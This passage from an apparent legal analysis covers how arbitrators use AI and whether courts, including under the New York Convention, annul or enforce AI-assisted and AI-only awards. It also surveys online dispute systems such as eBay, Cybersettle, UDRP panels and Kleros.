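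The judge took the same approach in rejecting LaPaglia's argument about the amount in dispute. He had won nothing, so the award on its face was worth zero. He argued that if he won a new arbitration, his legal fees would easily exceed the $75,000 minimum for disputes between citizens of different states. The judge found that he had neither estimated the fees nor given facts to support such a large sum, when his damages would be only $9,800.16 even if tripled. She also held that *Badgerow* prevented her from counting what he might win in a new arbitration.

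A customer who loses a small claim will therefore usually have to challenge the arbitrator's use of AI in state court, as the builder would. A state court can annul the award, but its decision won't bind courts in other states, and state trial judges often publish no opinion. In LaPaglia's case, a Washington state court had confirmed the award at Valve's request in June 2025. Arbitrators have the most reason to use AI in small cases, where fees are low, so federal courts may hear few of the disputes in which improper delegation is most likely.

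A claimant can sometimes avoid this problem by starting in federal court. LaPaglia went straight to arbitration. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in the Chateau Marmont case suggests that if he had first filed his antitrust claim in federal court and the court had stayed the lawsuit, the same court could have considered his challenge to the award.

### What arbitral guidelines require

Several organisations have written guidelines for arbitrators who use AI. They agree that the arbitrator must make the decision, but differ on what the arbitrator has to tell the parties. The table summarises three that Aceris Law compares.

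| Guideline | Delegation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (2025) | Arbitrators should not give up decision-making powers, and should avoid delegating legal analysis or research that could influence a decision | Encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using a tool, and not to use it if they disagree |
| Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (2024) | Arbitrators may not delegate any part of the personal mandate | No general duty, but arbitrators must disclose AI-generated information from outside the record before relying on it |
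| National Academy of Arbitrators, for labour cases (2026) | AI may assist with a decision-making function only if both parties consent | Arbitrators must disclose the use of generative AI for research, summaries of evidence or drafting |

In its 2025 guidance, the American Arbitration Association likewise expects decisions to reflect the arbitrator's "independent evaluation and reasoning", as Gleiss Lutz reports. Guidelines from the Vienna International Arbitral Centre and the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission (CIETAC) also treat AI as an aid and leave the decision to the arbitrators.

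The Chartered Institute's wording on research is hard to apply. Legal research is useful only if it can influence a decision, so an arbitrator who took it literally could hardly use AI for research. The Quebec court was more realistic in accepting research assistants as long as the arbitrator remains responsible.

The Silicon Valley rule on outside information would probably have saved Jeanniot's award. If he had shown the parties the five authorities before relying on them, their lawyers could have discovered within minutes that none existed. The rule would also have given Valve and LaPaglia a chance to correct the sentence about Sony and Microsoft. Telling the parties only that the arbitrator uses AI would have helped much less, because it would have given them nothing to check.

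These guidelines are not law, unlike California's statutory ban on delegation. An arbitrator who ignores them may only have fallen short of best practice, which was not enough in *P v Q*. If the parties write the guidelines into their agreement, however, ignoring them is a departure from the agreed procedure, the ground that succeeded in Quebec. The parties can also agree to more use of AI, as they do when they choose the AAA's AI-led process. Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, warns that an award is at risk if the arbitrator uses AI for tasks relevant to the decision without every party's explicit consent.

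### The problem of proof

Suppose two arbitrators handle similar cases. The first studies the file, reaches a decision and writes the award, then adds a few more precedents from an AI tool without checking them, and some are invented. The second never opens the file. A good model writes the whole award, and the arbitrator signs it after checking that every citation is real. The second arbitrator has plainly delegated the decision, but the first arbitrator's award is far more likely to be annulled, because the losing party can find the invented precedents.

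Jeffrey Hamera, a lawyer at Duane Morris, told Law360 that Jeanniot's use of AI was "a little behind the curve" and that the case was something of an anomaly. As more arbitrators check citations, or use tools that do it for them, fewer awards will contain such obvious evidence. Courts would then catch careless arbitrators more often than those who let software decide the case.

Even strange mistakes aren't always a sign that someone used AI. Law360's *Trade Court Spares Attys Sanctions Over 'Outlandish' Errors* describes three American lawyers who convinced a judge that the errors in their brief were editing mistakes, not AI hallucinations.

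Human assistants are easier to detect than AI. Russia could point to Valasek's hours because he had billed for them, and its linguist could look for one particular person's writing. AI use creates no billing record of hours worked, and an arbitrator on a flat fee doesn't have to account for any hours. The arbitrator can also ask the model to imitate their own style.

AI can also influence an arbitrator who does read the file. Gleiss Lutz warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. A lawyer who reads the model's summary of the window dispute before the builder's site diary may see the diary differently as a result, yet sincerely believe that the decision was independent. Searching the award or the lawyer's computer could not settle whether it was.

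Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. Such a record would show whether Jeanniot wrote his reasoning before he asked for authorities, but the losing party would first have to obtain it. In the earlier case of *P v Q*, the English court refused to order disclosure of the tribunal's communications with its secretary. The secrecy of deliberations, which Sheehan gave as a reason against delegation, can therefore also prevent a party from discovering that an arbitrator delegated.

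At the start of the case, the parties could require the arbitrator to save every prompt and answer, and to give them to a judge in private if someone challenges the award with specific evidence. The records would not reveal a tool that the arbitrator used secretly on another device, but they would give an honest arbitrator a way to prove who decided the case.

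## Whether foreign courts must enforce an AI-made award

If the loser keeps its money in another country, the winner has to ask a court there to enforce the award, even if the award has survived every challenge at the seat. In most countries, the New York Convention determines when the court must agree. No court appears to have decided how the Convention applies to an award that AI made or helped to make. The Quebec annulment concerned a domestic award, and an April 2026 article on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*, found no enforcing court that had faced the question. Any answer is therefore a prediction based on the treaty's text and on how courts have treated human arbitrators.

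Suppose that the Chicago builder orders windows for a larger project from a factory in Montreal. The windows arrive late, and the builder wins $400,000 in arbitration. The factory, whose bank accounts are all in Montreal, refuses to pay. The seat is either Amsterdam or Chicago, so in Montreal the award is foreign in both cases. The arbitration could have taken any of these forms:

1. The contract does not mention AI. The parties appoint a construction lawyer, who has a language model write the award and signs it without telling them.
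2. The parties agree to AI-led arbitration, and a human arbitrator signs the award.
3. The parties agree to AI-only arbitration.

The builder can take the award and the arbitration agreement to the Montreal court without first having a Dutch or American court approve the award. The Convention's drafters abolished the approval step, as one of them, Pieter Sanders, recalled in ICCA's handbook for judges. The Montreal court must then enforce the award unless the factory proves one of the five grounds for refusal in Article V(1), or the court finds one of the two in Article V(2). ICCA tells judges to read these grounds narrowly and, where the treaty's wording is ambiguous, to choose the meaning that favours enforcement.

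### Whether the output is an award

Article I applies the Convention to "arbitral awards" without defining them. Some governments wanted a definition in 1958, but the conference left it out, partly to allow for different legal systems, according to *Interpreting the New York Convention in line with Dispute Resolution* (2025), a proposal by Bahrain to the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL. Article I describes the parties to a dispute as persons, "whether physical or legal", but has no similar description of arbitrators.

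Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) asked three specialists whether an award has to come from a human. They were Federico Ast, who founded the dispute platform Kleros; Sophie Nappert, an arbitrator in London; and Pietro Ortolani, a professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Ast and Ortolani both start from the fact that the Convention does not say whether arbitrators must be human. Ast reads it as requiring only a binding decision by a competent tribunal under a valid agreement. Ortolani adds that some countries let companies act as arbitrators, so it is hard to find a principle common to all legal systems that only humans can do the job.

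Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik (2021), in *Use of AI-Based Technologies in International Commercial Arbitration*, note that Article I(2) of the Convention includes awards by "permanent arbitral bodies". They conclude that legal persons can make awards, and that the Convention may not restrict AI either, since it doesn't mention it.

This only partly supports the argument, because the permanent bodies of 1958 were institutions with human panels. Ortolani also concedes that companies very rarely act as arbitrators, and that a rule allowing them to do so might not extend to software, which has no legal personality.

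Nappert thinks there is a valid argument that the Convention's idea of an award includes a human element, which AI can enhance but not replace. She draws on a school of legal philosophy which holds that people want to be ruled thoughtfully rather than mechanically. She also argues that legal reasoning depends on knowledge, which requires someone who knows, and she doubts that AI knows anything. Ast replies that courts should look at the quality of the reasoning rather than its author, because an invented reason is just as bad from a senior partner as from a language model.

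Nappert explains well why people might want a human arbitrator, but a judge would still have to find that requirement in the treaty. Lehmann, in *The New York Convention's Borderline*, tries to derive it from the legal effects of arbitration. Under Article II, an arbitration agreement takes a dispute away from the courts, and under Article III other countries must treat the award as binding. Lehmann argues that states accepted those consequences only for a process in which someone looks for a just and fair result. If two companies agreed to settle their dispute by tossing a coin, the result would not be an award, even if a witness wrote it up as one. Lehmann thinks the same is true of a language model's decision, because the model predicts what arbitrators would probably say and has no opinion about what is fair.

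The coin example shows that consent alone can't turn just any procedure into arbitration. But it proves less about software, which, unlike a coin or an astrologer, bases its answer on both sides' evidence. Lehmann also limits the conclusion to present models, so it might not hold for better ones.

The preference for enforcement does not settle the matter either, because it concerns how readily judges should enforce awards, not what counts as an award. An AI-led award qualifies even under Lehmann's definition, provided that the human arbitrator verifies the draft and forms an opinion on the case. An AI-only output is much less likely to qualify, and Article IV adds to the doubt by requiring a "duly authenticated" award, which normally means proof that the arbitrators' signatures are genuine. Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik would accept the AI system's own unique mark instead. The mark would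 show where the document came from, but Lehmann's objection would remain.

A court might rule on this before there is any award. If the factory ignored the AI-only clause and sued in Montreal, the builder could rely on Article II, which requires courts to send the parties to arbitration unless the agreement is "null and void, inoperative or incapable of being performed". Under ICCA's checklist, the judge asks at this stage whether the process qualifies as arbitration. The factory could argue that it does not, or that nobody can perform the agreement because the provider has withdrawn the model. Losing at this stage would be better for the builder than paying for an arbitration and winning an award it could not enforce.

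### The grounds for refusing enforcement

Article V(1)(a) applies when a party lacked the legal capacity to make the arbitration agreement or when the agreement is invalid. Validity is judged under the law the parties chose for the agreement or, if they chose none, the law of the country where the award was made. This could matter for AI-only arbitration in Amsterdam, because Dutch law requires arbitrators to be natural persons. The factory would argue that this makes the whole agreement invalid. The builder could reply that only the choice of arbitrator is invalid, but that would concede that the software should not have decided the case.

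Under Article V(1)(b), a court can refuse enforcement if the losing party did not receive proper notice of the arbitration or was otherwise unable to present its case. The April article on Kluwer Arbitration Blog points out that a model may base an award on arguments or authorities that neither side raised or had a chance to answer. Ohnoutková (2025), in *Limitation on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Arbitration*, explains that parties are also entitled to have the tribunal consider their submissions. Software that dropped half of the factory's delivery records would violate that right. In 1983 a court in Bremen refused to enforce an award because the losing party had never learned the other side's arguments.

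The factory would also have to show that the outcome would probably have been different without the violation. This is always partly guesswork with a human arbitrator, but it might be easier with AI-only arbitration. If the provider had kept the same version of the software, someone could rerun the case with the missing records and see whether the result changed.

Article V(1)(c) applies when an award decides something that the parties did not submit. Suppose they submitted only a claim for late delivery, and the model detected scratched frames in the photographs and added $30,000 for them. The court could refuse to enforce the $30,000 and still enforce the rest. It would only need to compare the award with the submission, so it makes little difference whether a person or a model exceeded the submission.

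Article V(1)(d) is the most important ground for refusing enforcement over undisclosed AI use. It applies if the composition of the tribunal or the procedure did not follow the parties' agreement or, where they agreed nothing on the point, the law of the seat. According to the April article, it becomes relevant when the parties' rules or a procedural order restricted AI use and the arbitrator ignored the restriction. Without such a restriction, Article V(1)(d) does not oblige the arbitrator to disclose anything.

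Ast takes the broader view that a signature on an award implies that the arbitrator thought about the case. On this view, an arbitrator who merely signs a model's draft has not given the parties what they agreed to, and the same would be true if an intern had made the decision. Ast's reading fits the Convention's text better, because the ground covers the tribunal's composition as well as its procedure. If the parties chose a lawyer and software decided, they did not get the tribunal they chose. The provision that the Quebec court used in *ARIHQ* closely mirrors this ground, and Noerr considers that the judgment's principles apply under the Convention too.

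Even so, Wolters Kluwer reports that most courts require either a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik write that a party that knew about a defect in the tribunal's composition must also have objected during the arbitration. The factory had little chance to object, because the arbitrator kept the AI use secret.

Article V(1)(e) applies if the award is not yet binding, or if a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it. Ortolani thinks a Dutch court could annul a machine's decision, or treat it as if it did not exist, because of the natural-person rule. But the factory would have to go to the Dutch court and win, because it is not enough that the court would have annulled the award if asked.

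The two grounds in Article V(2) depend on the law of the country where the winner seeks enforcement. One covers subjects that the country does not allow arbitrators to decide, such as criminal guilt or the custody of children. A claim over late windows is not one of these subjects, whether a person or an AI decides it.

The other, Article V(2)(b), allows a court to refuse an award that is contrary to its country's public policy. ICCA describes public policy as fundamental principles of justice or morality and rules that serve a state's essential interests, so an award doesn't violate it merely because local law would have required something different. *Public Policy and the Enforcement of AI-Generated Arbitral Awards*, a 2025 article in the Journal of International Arbitration, identifies three difficulties for AI-only awards: rules that arbitrators must be natural persons, the need to give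 reasons, and biased software.

A domestic rule on who may arbitrate is a weak reason to refuse a foreign award, unless the court considers the rule fundamental. The April article contends that an AI system's reasoning is probabilistic rather than deliberative, so an award may look reasoned without being so. This argument is not much stronger, because parties can often agree to an award without any reasons. Courts enforce such awards, so it would be odd for them to refuse an award because a machine wrote its reasons.

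Bias is a more serious concern. Nappert correctly observes that Article V of the Convention does not list an arbitrator's lack of impartiality as a separate ground for refusal. But Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik treat it as a matter of public policy, and it is hard to imagine a court enforcing an award from software that someone had set to favour builders. Ast suggests running several independent models and requiring them to agree, which would help only if they did not share a bias.

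### Which objections the parties can give up

A contract that chooses AI arbitration might also say that neither side will resist enforcement because an AI made the award. Nappert thinks such an agreement is valid, subject to mandatory laws, but that it can override only Article V(1), not Article V(2). The treaty's structure supports her view. Only the losing party can raise the grounds in Article V(1), while a court can apply Article V(2) on its own initiative, because those grounds protect the state's interests as well as the party's.

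But the parties can waive some grounds in Article V(1) more effectively than others. Agreeing to AI works best against ground (d), which applies when the tribunal differs from the one the parties agreed on. It can't cure ground (a), because if the arbitration agreement is invalid, a waiver inside it probably is too. Under ground (b), the factory can give up a hearing, but a judge would be slow to conclude that it had also allowed the software to ignore half its evidence. For ground (e), the law of the seat determines whether the parties can give up in advance the right to seek annulment. Switzerland allows this when neither party is based there, but many countries do not.

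Ast would give consent more weight. He thinks courts should not use public policy to protect sophisticated parties from their own choice if they gave genuine, informed consent before the dispute. He would keep the public policy exception in Article V(2)(b) for people who could not understand what they were accepting. The builder and the factory would meet his standard for consent, but a customer who ticked a box for a phone plan might not. Ast has a stake in the answer because his company offers dispute resolution that combines AI with a blockchain.

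His test is a sensible way to decide whether AI arbitration was unfair to the losing party, but public policy covers more than fairness to the parties. A court would refuse to enforce an award that ordered the payment of a bribe, even if both companies had fully understood the bargain.

Ortolani thinks the answer depends on the law that governs the arbitration. Mandatory rules might forbid parties from letting a machine make the whole decision, and he thinks consent could not cure a grave breach of the EU's AI Act. He considers it an open question whether a court could then refuse enforcement under Article V(2)(b).

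Nappert is right that private parties cannot tell a court to ignore its own public policy, but Ast has the better argument about what the court should find. If two companies knowingly chose software to decide their dispute and it treated them fairly, the lack of a human arbitrator does not by itself make the award offensive to justice, unless the enforcing country's law makes human judgment a fundamental requirement.

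### The likely results in Montreal

| Form of arbitration | Seat in Amsterdam | Seat in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed AI drafting | Enforced, unless the factory proves that the arbitrator did not decide the case | The same |
| Agreed AI-led award | Enforced | Enforced |
| Agreed AI-only award | Refused, if the factory has the award annulled in time | Probably refused, but this is the least certain result |

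If the lawyer secretly used a model, the document is an award on its face, and the factory has to prove that something was wrong with it. If the lawyer studied the file and checked the draft, Article V(1)(d) should not prevent enforcement. If the lawyer signed the draft without reading it, the court should refuse enforcement, because the factory agreed to that person's judgment and never received it. However, the factory will rarely have evidence of this unless the award contains an obvious mistake.

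The choice of seat makes little difference to this result. The factory could first ask a court in Amsterdam or Chicago to annul the award, and if it succeeded, it could use ground (e) to resist enforcement in Montreal. The *Yukos* case suggests that annulment would be difficult in Amsterdam. There, the Dutch courts found it enough that the arbitrators had adopted text an assistant might have written. In Chicago, the factory would have to argue that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers or committed misconduct.

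The AI-led award is the safest of the three. The factory agreed to have software draft it, so ground (d) now favours the builder, and the human arbitrator satisfies the Dutch natural-person rule. The factory would have a good objection only if the arbitrator had signed the award without the promised review, or if the software had caused some other unfairness, such as losing evidence.

The seat matters a great deal for the AI-only award. If the seat is Amsterdam, the factory can ask a Dutch court to annul the award because no natural person made it, and then rely on ground (e) in Montreal. Under Article V, a court "may" refuse enforcement but does not have to, and French courts have sometimes enforced awards that courts at the seat had annulled. A Montreal judge would have little reason to enforce this one, since the parties chose a country whose law forbids what they did. If the factory missed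 the Dutch deadline, it would have to argue that the arbitration agreement was invalid or that the output was never an award, and the result would be less predictable.

The law in Chicago is less clear. An American court would probably not accept software as an arbitrator under the FAA, but it might conclude that there was no award to annul. The factory could still show that ruling to the Montreal court. If no American court had ruled, the Montreal judge would have to be the first to decide the question.

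That judge would find support for both sides in the Quebec judgment. The court annulled the award in *ARIHQ* because the parties were entitled to the decision-maker they had chosen, which helps the builder because the parties here chose software. But Wolters Kluwer reports that the court also doubted whether AI can exercise discretion and worried that its use could undermine public confidence in justice. On balance, a refusal is more likely, because although the factory has to prove the grounds in Article V(1), the builder must first produce an award, and no court is known to have accepted one from software alone.

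### An arbitrator who must sign whatever the software decides

The builder and the factory might try to have humans sign a machine's decision. Ortolani considers an agreement that requires a human tribunal to issue an AI system's output as an award without changing its substance. Nobody has deceived anyone here, because the arbitrators are doing what the parties asked.

Ortolani compares the result to a consent award. Parties who settle during an arbitration can ask the tribunal to record their settlement as an award, which makes it easier to enforce if one of them later refuses to pay. The arbitrators do not decide who was right there either. But Ortolani notes that the parties to a consent award agreed on its content, while here the AI system produced it.

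A factory that settles for $400,000 knows the figure when it signs, while one that agrees to accept the software's answer might owe nothing or $2 million. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a tribunal can also object to recording a settlement, for example because it looks like a way to launder money, but the arbitrators in Ortolani's case have promised not to object to anything.

Lehmann considers it an evasion of the Convention for an arbitrator to certify a result that came from somewhere else, because the arbitrator has not decided the dispute. If a signature were enough, Lehmann argues, people could turn anything into an award. Lehmann does not think settlements undermine this argument, because only those that follow proper arbitral proceedings can be enforced abroad as awards.

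One court has nevertheless enforced a similar award. In 2020 two Mexican parties to a rental contract took their dispute to Kleros, where three anonymous online jurors voted on it. A human arbitrator copied the result into an award, and a court in the state of Jalisco granted enforcement in May 2021. According to Lehmann, the arbitrator had pretended to reach the decision independently. The case shows that a court may enforce a copied decision, but it is a poor guide to how courts would treat an AI-made award under the Convention, since both parties and the arbitrator were in Mexico and people had voted on the outcome.

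A foreign court that knew about the arrangement would probably treat the award much like an AI-only one. The builder could argue that the factory got the tribunal and procedure it agreed to, so ground (d) does not apply. The factory's best reply would be that the human signature added nothing. In Amsterdam, it could also ask a Dutch court to disregard the signature and apply the natural-person rule.

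### Amending the Convention or interpreting it differently

None of the three specialists thinks states need to rewrite the Convention. Ast says it accommodated earlier digital technology without amendment, and Nappert would rather clarify the meaning of an award, a properly constituted tribunal and public policy. Ortolani doubts an amendment is feasible, because enough countries would take years to ratify it, and in the meantime some would be bound by the new text and others only by the old one. Lehmann agrees that enforcing AI-assisted awards requires no change, but thinks states would have to amend the Convention or make a new one before courts could enforce decisions made purely by AI.

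Ortolani thinks a non-binding recommendation on how to read the existing text is more realistic, and there is a precedent. Article II's examples of a written agreement include an exchange of letters or telegrams. In 2006 UNCITRAL recommended reading the article flexibly so that it would also cover electronic communications. In July 2026 it adopted another recommendation, on awards in electronic form.

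The new recommendation covers the form of an award and does not make software an arbitrator. Bahrain's 2025 draft shows how easily people could confuse the form of an award with the question of who may decide it. The draft proposed reading the Convention in a "technologically neutral manner" and treating an electronic award as an original if there was reliable assurance that nobody had altered it. A digital file can meet that test whether a person or a program decided the case. The test therefore helps meet Article IV's authentication requirement, but does not settle whether the decision in the file counts as an award.

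UNCITRAL has also begun to consider AI itself. In February it held a colloquium in New York with a panel on how arbitrators' use of AI affects recognition and enforcement (UNCITRAL, 2026). In July the commission decided to continue its research on AI in arbitration, mediation and online platforms, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), a report by observers from a Russian legal research centre. The drafting work it announced for its dispute settlement group was on remote hearings and remote mediation, so a recommendation on AI-made awards is unlikely to appear soon.

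*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the Journal of International Arbitration, makes a more detailed proposal that would treat AI-assisted and AI-only arbitration separately. In AI-assisted arbitration, human arbitrators would remain fully responsible for the facts, the legal reasoning and the signed award. They could use AI for research, translation and drafting, but would have to disclose this, give both sides equal access and control which version they used.

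On the second track, a certified AI system would decide the merits. The article recommends this only in small pilot schemes for simple, low-value disputes that arise in large numbers. The parties would have to consent explicitly, the provider could not change the system during a case, and a human would check that the process was lawful and fair.

For both tracks, the article proposes a file that a court could examine without rehearing the case. It would identify the tools and their versions, report anything that went wrong, and include sealed logs. It would also contain a hash of each document, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters it. With this file, the factory could show that the system never processed its delivery records, and the builder could show that the parties got the version they had agreed to.

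The file would make grounds (b) and (d) much easier to apply. According to the article, though, the codes can reveal tampering with recorded steps but can't guarantee that the record is complete or the decision correct. On the second track, the human checks the process but not the merits, so a Dutch court would probably still find that no natural person had decided the dispute.

A country can choose to enforce AI-only awards without waiting for UNCITRAL. The Convention sets a minimum, and Article VII lets the winner rely on any national law or treaty more favourable to enforcement. Quebec could therefore pass a law making foreign AI-only awards enforceable between businesses, and the builder could use it in Montreal. The law would not bind courts in other countries.

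## Online platforms and decisions that bind without an award

A winner needs an award mainly because the loser may refuse to pay. If someone other than the loser already holds the money, the winner may not need a court.

Suppose the builder had put the last $20,000 into escrow before the window work began, so that a third party held the money and could release it only on agreed conditions. The two firms tell this escrow agent to pay whichever of them an AI system names. The system names the subcontractor, and the agent pays without anyone having to decide whether the output was an award under the FAA. The builder can still sue, perhaps by arguing that it never validly agreed to the arrangement, but it now has to start the lawsuit and prove its case while the subcontractor keeps the money.

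A private decision can take effect without an award in three main ways:

1. **A contractually binding determination.** The parties promise to accept someone's answer. If the loser breaks the promise, the winner can sue for breach of contract.
2. **A platform's own decision.** The company that runs a marketplace or payment service decides, then uses its control over the users' accounts to carry out the decision.
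3. **Automatic execution from escrow.** The parties lock up money before any dispute, and the decision itself triggers the payment.

Online dispute resolution (ODR) systems have used all three, often in combination, and most of them do not have software judge the dispute.

| System | Who decides | What software does | How the result takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | The company, if buyer and seller don't settle | Guides the parties toward a settlement and handles routine claims | The company moves money between accounts |
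| Cybersettle and Smartsettle | The parties, through secret bids | Compares the bids and works out a figure | The parties have a binding settlement contract |
| Domain-name panels | One or three human panellists | Handles the filing | The registrar transfers or cancels the name |
| Taobao's user juries | Volunteer buyers and sellers | Assigns cases and counts votes | Taobao refunds the buyer or pays the seller |
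| Kleros | Paid jurors who hold its digital token | Selects jurors, counts votes and pays them | A program releases locked funds, or a partner company pays |

### Marketplaces that control the money

If a buyer on eBay complains that a $60 jacket arrived torn, the seller has three business days to resolve the complaint. After that, either party can ask eBay to step in. If eBay decides for the buyer, it refunds the $60 and recovers the money from the seller. PayPal's process is similar. PayPal can hold the disputed sum while the two sides talk, and the buyer has 20 days to turn the dispute into a claim that PayPal decides.

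Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal until 2011, put their total at about 60 million disputes a year, with software resolving about 90% of them without an employee's help. eBay owned PayPal at the time. The companies separated in 2015, and neither appears to publish a current total. In many of these cases the software collected details of what had gone wrong, suggested common solutions and let the two sides choose one, so the 90% figure is better evidence that software can help people settle than that it can judge who is right.

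The seller agreed to this process in eBay's terms and can still take the buyer to court, but few sellers would do that over a jacket. So eBay's decision settles the dispute in practice, though it lacks the legal force of an award.

The European Union's online dispute resolution (ODR) platform had no such control over money. It opened in 2016 and passed consumers' complaints to traders, who could ignore them. Only about 200 cases a year reached a dispute resolution body, and the EU closed the platform on July 20, 2025. SquareTrade, an outside company that mediated many of eBay's early disputes, stopped doing so in 2008.

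Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, began sending some disputes to juries of its own users in 2012. In an early version, up to 31 volunteers reviewed the evidence online, and the first side to get 16 votes won. Sellers worried that buyers, who greatly outnumber them on the site, would side with one another. Kwan, Yang and Zhang tested this with Taobao's data in *Crowd-judging on Two-Sided Platforms* and found that a seller on the jury was about 10% more likely than a buyer to vote for the seller. The bias shrank as jurors gained experience, and the researchers estimated that it changed the outcome in no more than 2% of cases.

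### Settling by secret bids

Cybersettle, launched in 1998 for insurance claims, automated the last stage of a negotiation. Each side enters a series of secret figures, and the software compares them round by round. If the two figures in a round are close enough, the case settles for an amount between them.

Suppose the builder and the subcontractor use such a tool and agree on a margin of 10%. The builder offers $9,000, then $12,000, then $14,000. The subcontractor demands $20,000, then $17,000, then $15,000. The first two rounds fail, but the third pair is within the margin, so the software sets the settlement at $14,500. If no pair had come within the margin, neither firm would have learned how much the other was willing to concede.

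Smartsettle, a Canadian system, also lets each side make visible offers while keeping its real limit hidden. In 2019 it helped settle an English claim over £2,000 in unpaid course fees in less than an hour, after a three-month dispute. Cybersettle has reported more than 200,000 settlements, but that total is over a decade old, and neither tool seems to have current public figures.

Blind-bidding software calculates a result from figures the parties chose, without examining the site diary or determining who caused the delay. Each side controls the worst result it can get. A firm that agrees to accept an AI system's judgment gives up that control. People's willingness to accept binding results from bidding software is therefore weak evidence that they would accept binding judgments from an AI system.

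### Domain-name panels

Anyone who registers a .com address agrees to the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, adopted the policy in 1999 to deal with people who register other companies' trademarks as domain names. The trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Panellists decide from documents, and can only cancel the name, transfer it or leave it with the holder. The largest provider, the World Intellectual Property Organization, received 6,168 complaints in 2024.

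If the trademark owner wins, the registrar (the company that manages the registration) waits ten business days before transferring the domain name. A holder who files a lawsuit in that time can stop the transfer until the court case ends.

That right to sue is the main reason American courts have not treated UDRP decisions as arbitration under the FAA. In *Dluhos v. Strasberg* (2003), Eric Dluhos had lost the address leestrasberg.com, and the trial court reviewed the panel's decision as lightly as an arbitration award. The Third Circuit held that this was a mistake. The policy lets either side go to court before, during or after the panel's proceedings, so the panel's decision was not the kind of final settlement that the FAA protects. A court in Virginia had reached the same conclusion in *Parisi v. Netlearning* (2001).

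A UDRP decision is easier to overturn than an award, because a court considers the dispute afresh. It is also easier to carry out, because the registrar already controls the name. The ten-day pause makes the process much fairer to the loser, who can get a full court hearing before the registrar acts.

ICANN's rules define a panellist as "an individual", so software can't serve now. But ICANN could change that definition to allow machine decision-makers without asking Congress to amend the FAA.

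### Kleros and the jurors who bet on each other

Kleros, which has been deciding disputes since 2018, tries to do so without a company as intermediary. It runs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. A program on a blockchain, known as a smart contract, can hold money and pay it out when a condition is met. Huang and Harrington (2025), in *From Code to Court and Beyond*, give the example of travel insurance that pays as soon as a flight is cancelled. A program can check a flight schedule, but it can't determine whether a window frame leaks because of bad fitting or someone else's roofing. Kleros uses human jurors for that kind of question.

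*Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) describes how Kleros resolves disputes. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's digital token, PNK, in a court for a particular type of dispute. The program selects jurors at random, but a larger deposit improves their chances. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those in the majority earn a fee and a share of the tokens that the minority loses. The losing party can appeal, and according to Lehmann each appeal doubles the number of jurors and costs more. When the appeals end, the smart contract pays the winner.

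The payments are based on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who have to meet in New York but can't agree on a place beforehand often choose the same one because it stands out. Kleros assumes that the fair answer will stand out in the same way, so jurors who try to match each other will choose it.

But what stands out depends on who is choosing. Lehmann reports that Schelling's participants chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. *Guessing Is Not Judging*, by Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmueller (2026), uses the same puzzle and suggests Times Square.

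Lehmann uses an example of three jurors in a criminal case to show how this could go wrong. Two of them believe that the defendant is innocent, but they expect an ordinary juror to vote guilty. To protect their deposits, they vote guilty too, so the verdict is unanimous even though only one juror believes it.

Hochgürtel adds that disputes with an obvious answer usually settle, so the cases that reach Kleros tend not to have one. This is overstated for small claims. A company may refuse an obviously valid $60 refund because it expects the customer to give up, and jurors could easily agree on the right answer. The objection applies much better to a dispute like the one over the windows, where reasonable people could disagree about who caused the delay.

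Kleros has found evidence of a related problem in its busiest court, which decides whether entries belong on public lists. In *KIP-87* (2026), a proposal to token holders, Kleros staff reported that some jurors in 2025 had copied votes already cast instead of forming their own view. Hochgürtel describes Kleros as keeping votes secret until voting ends, as do Kyriakides and colleagues, but this court showed votes as they came in. *KIP-87* proposed a parallel court with hidden votes, which would stop jurors from copying one another but not from guessing how others will vote.

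Language models could make it easier for Kleros jurors to guess how the others will vote. A juror who is paid to match the others has a good reason to ask whichever model they are likely to ask. If most jurors did this, one model would in effect decide the dispute, although every vote would come from a human account.

Deposits create another weakness. Kyriakides and colleagues report that people who can afford large deposits often dominate the juror pools, and that some serve mainly to earn a return on their tokens. A customer who agrees to a "jury" may expect something closer to a random sample of the public.

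### How much Kleros decides

Kleros's caseload is small for a system that has attracted so much legal scholarship. In its review of 2025, Kleros (2026) counted 508 disputes in its list-curation court since the court opened, 235 of them in 2025. Most are disagreements about whether a blockchain address has the right label, rather than claims by one person against another.

Kleros's main commercial partner is Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, which sends it some customers' complaints about unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Kleros quotes a Lemon representative saying that more than 2.5 million users can resolve claims this way. By the time of the review, it had handled nearly 120 of these cases, or about one for every 21,000 users. Pilot schemes with local authorities in Argentina handled another three cases in Lavalle and nearly 15 in Junín.

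A change in Argentine rules could increase those numbers. Since August 2025, private organisations that the government accepts can act as consumer ombudsmen for companies that choose to join. An ombudsman's opinion becomes binding only if the consumer accepts it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so Kleros overstates the change when it describes its decisions as having force comparable to a court's. The consumer sees the result before deciding whether to be bound, which is far better consent than ticking a box when opening an account.

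A similar voting system handles much larger sums. Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election. Most contracts settle automatically, but users sometimes disagree about whether the event happened. Polymarket then refers the question to UMA, a protocol whose token holders vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. According to Hochgürtel, prediction markets now process billions of dollars in trades. The traders' money is already in the system and the vote determines who gets it, so the loser isn't ordered to pay.

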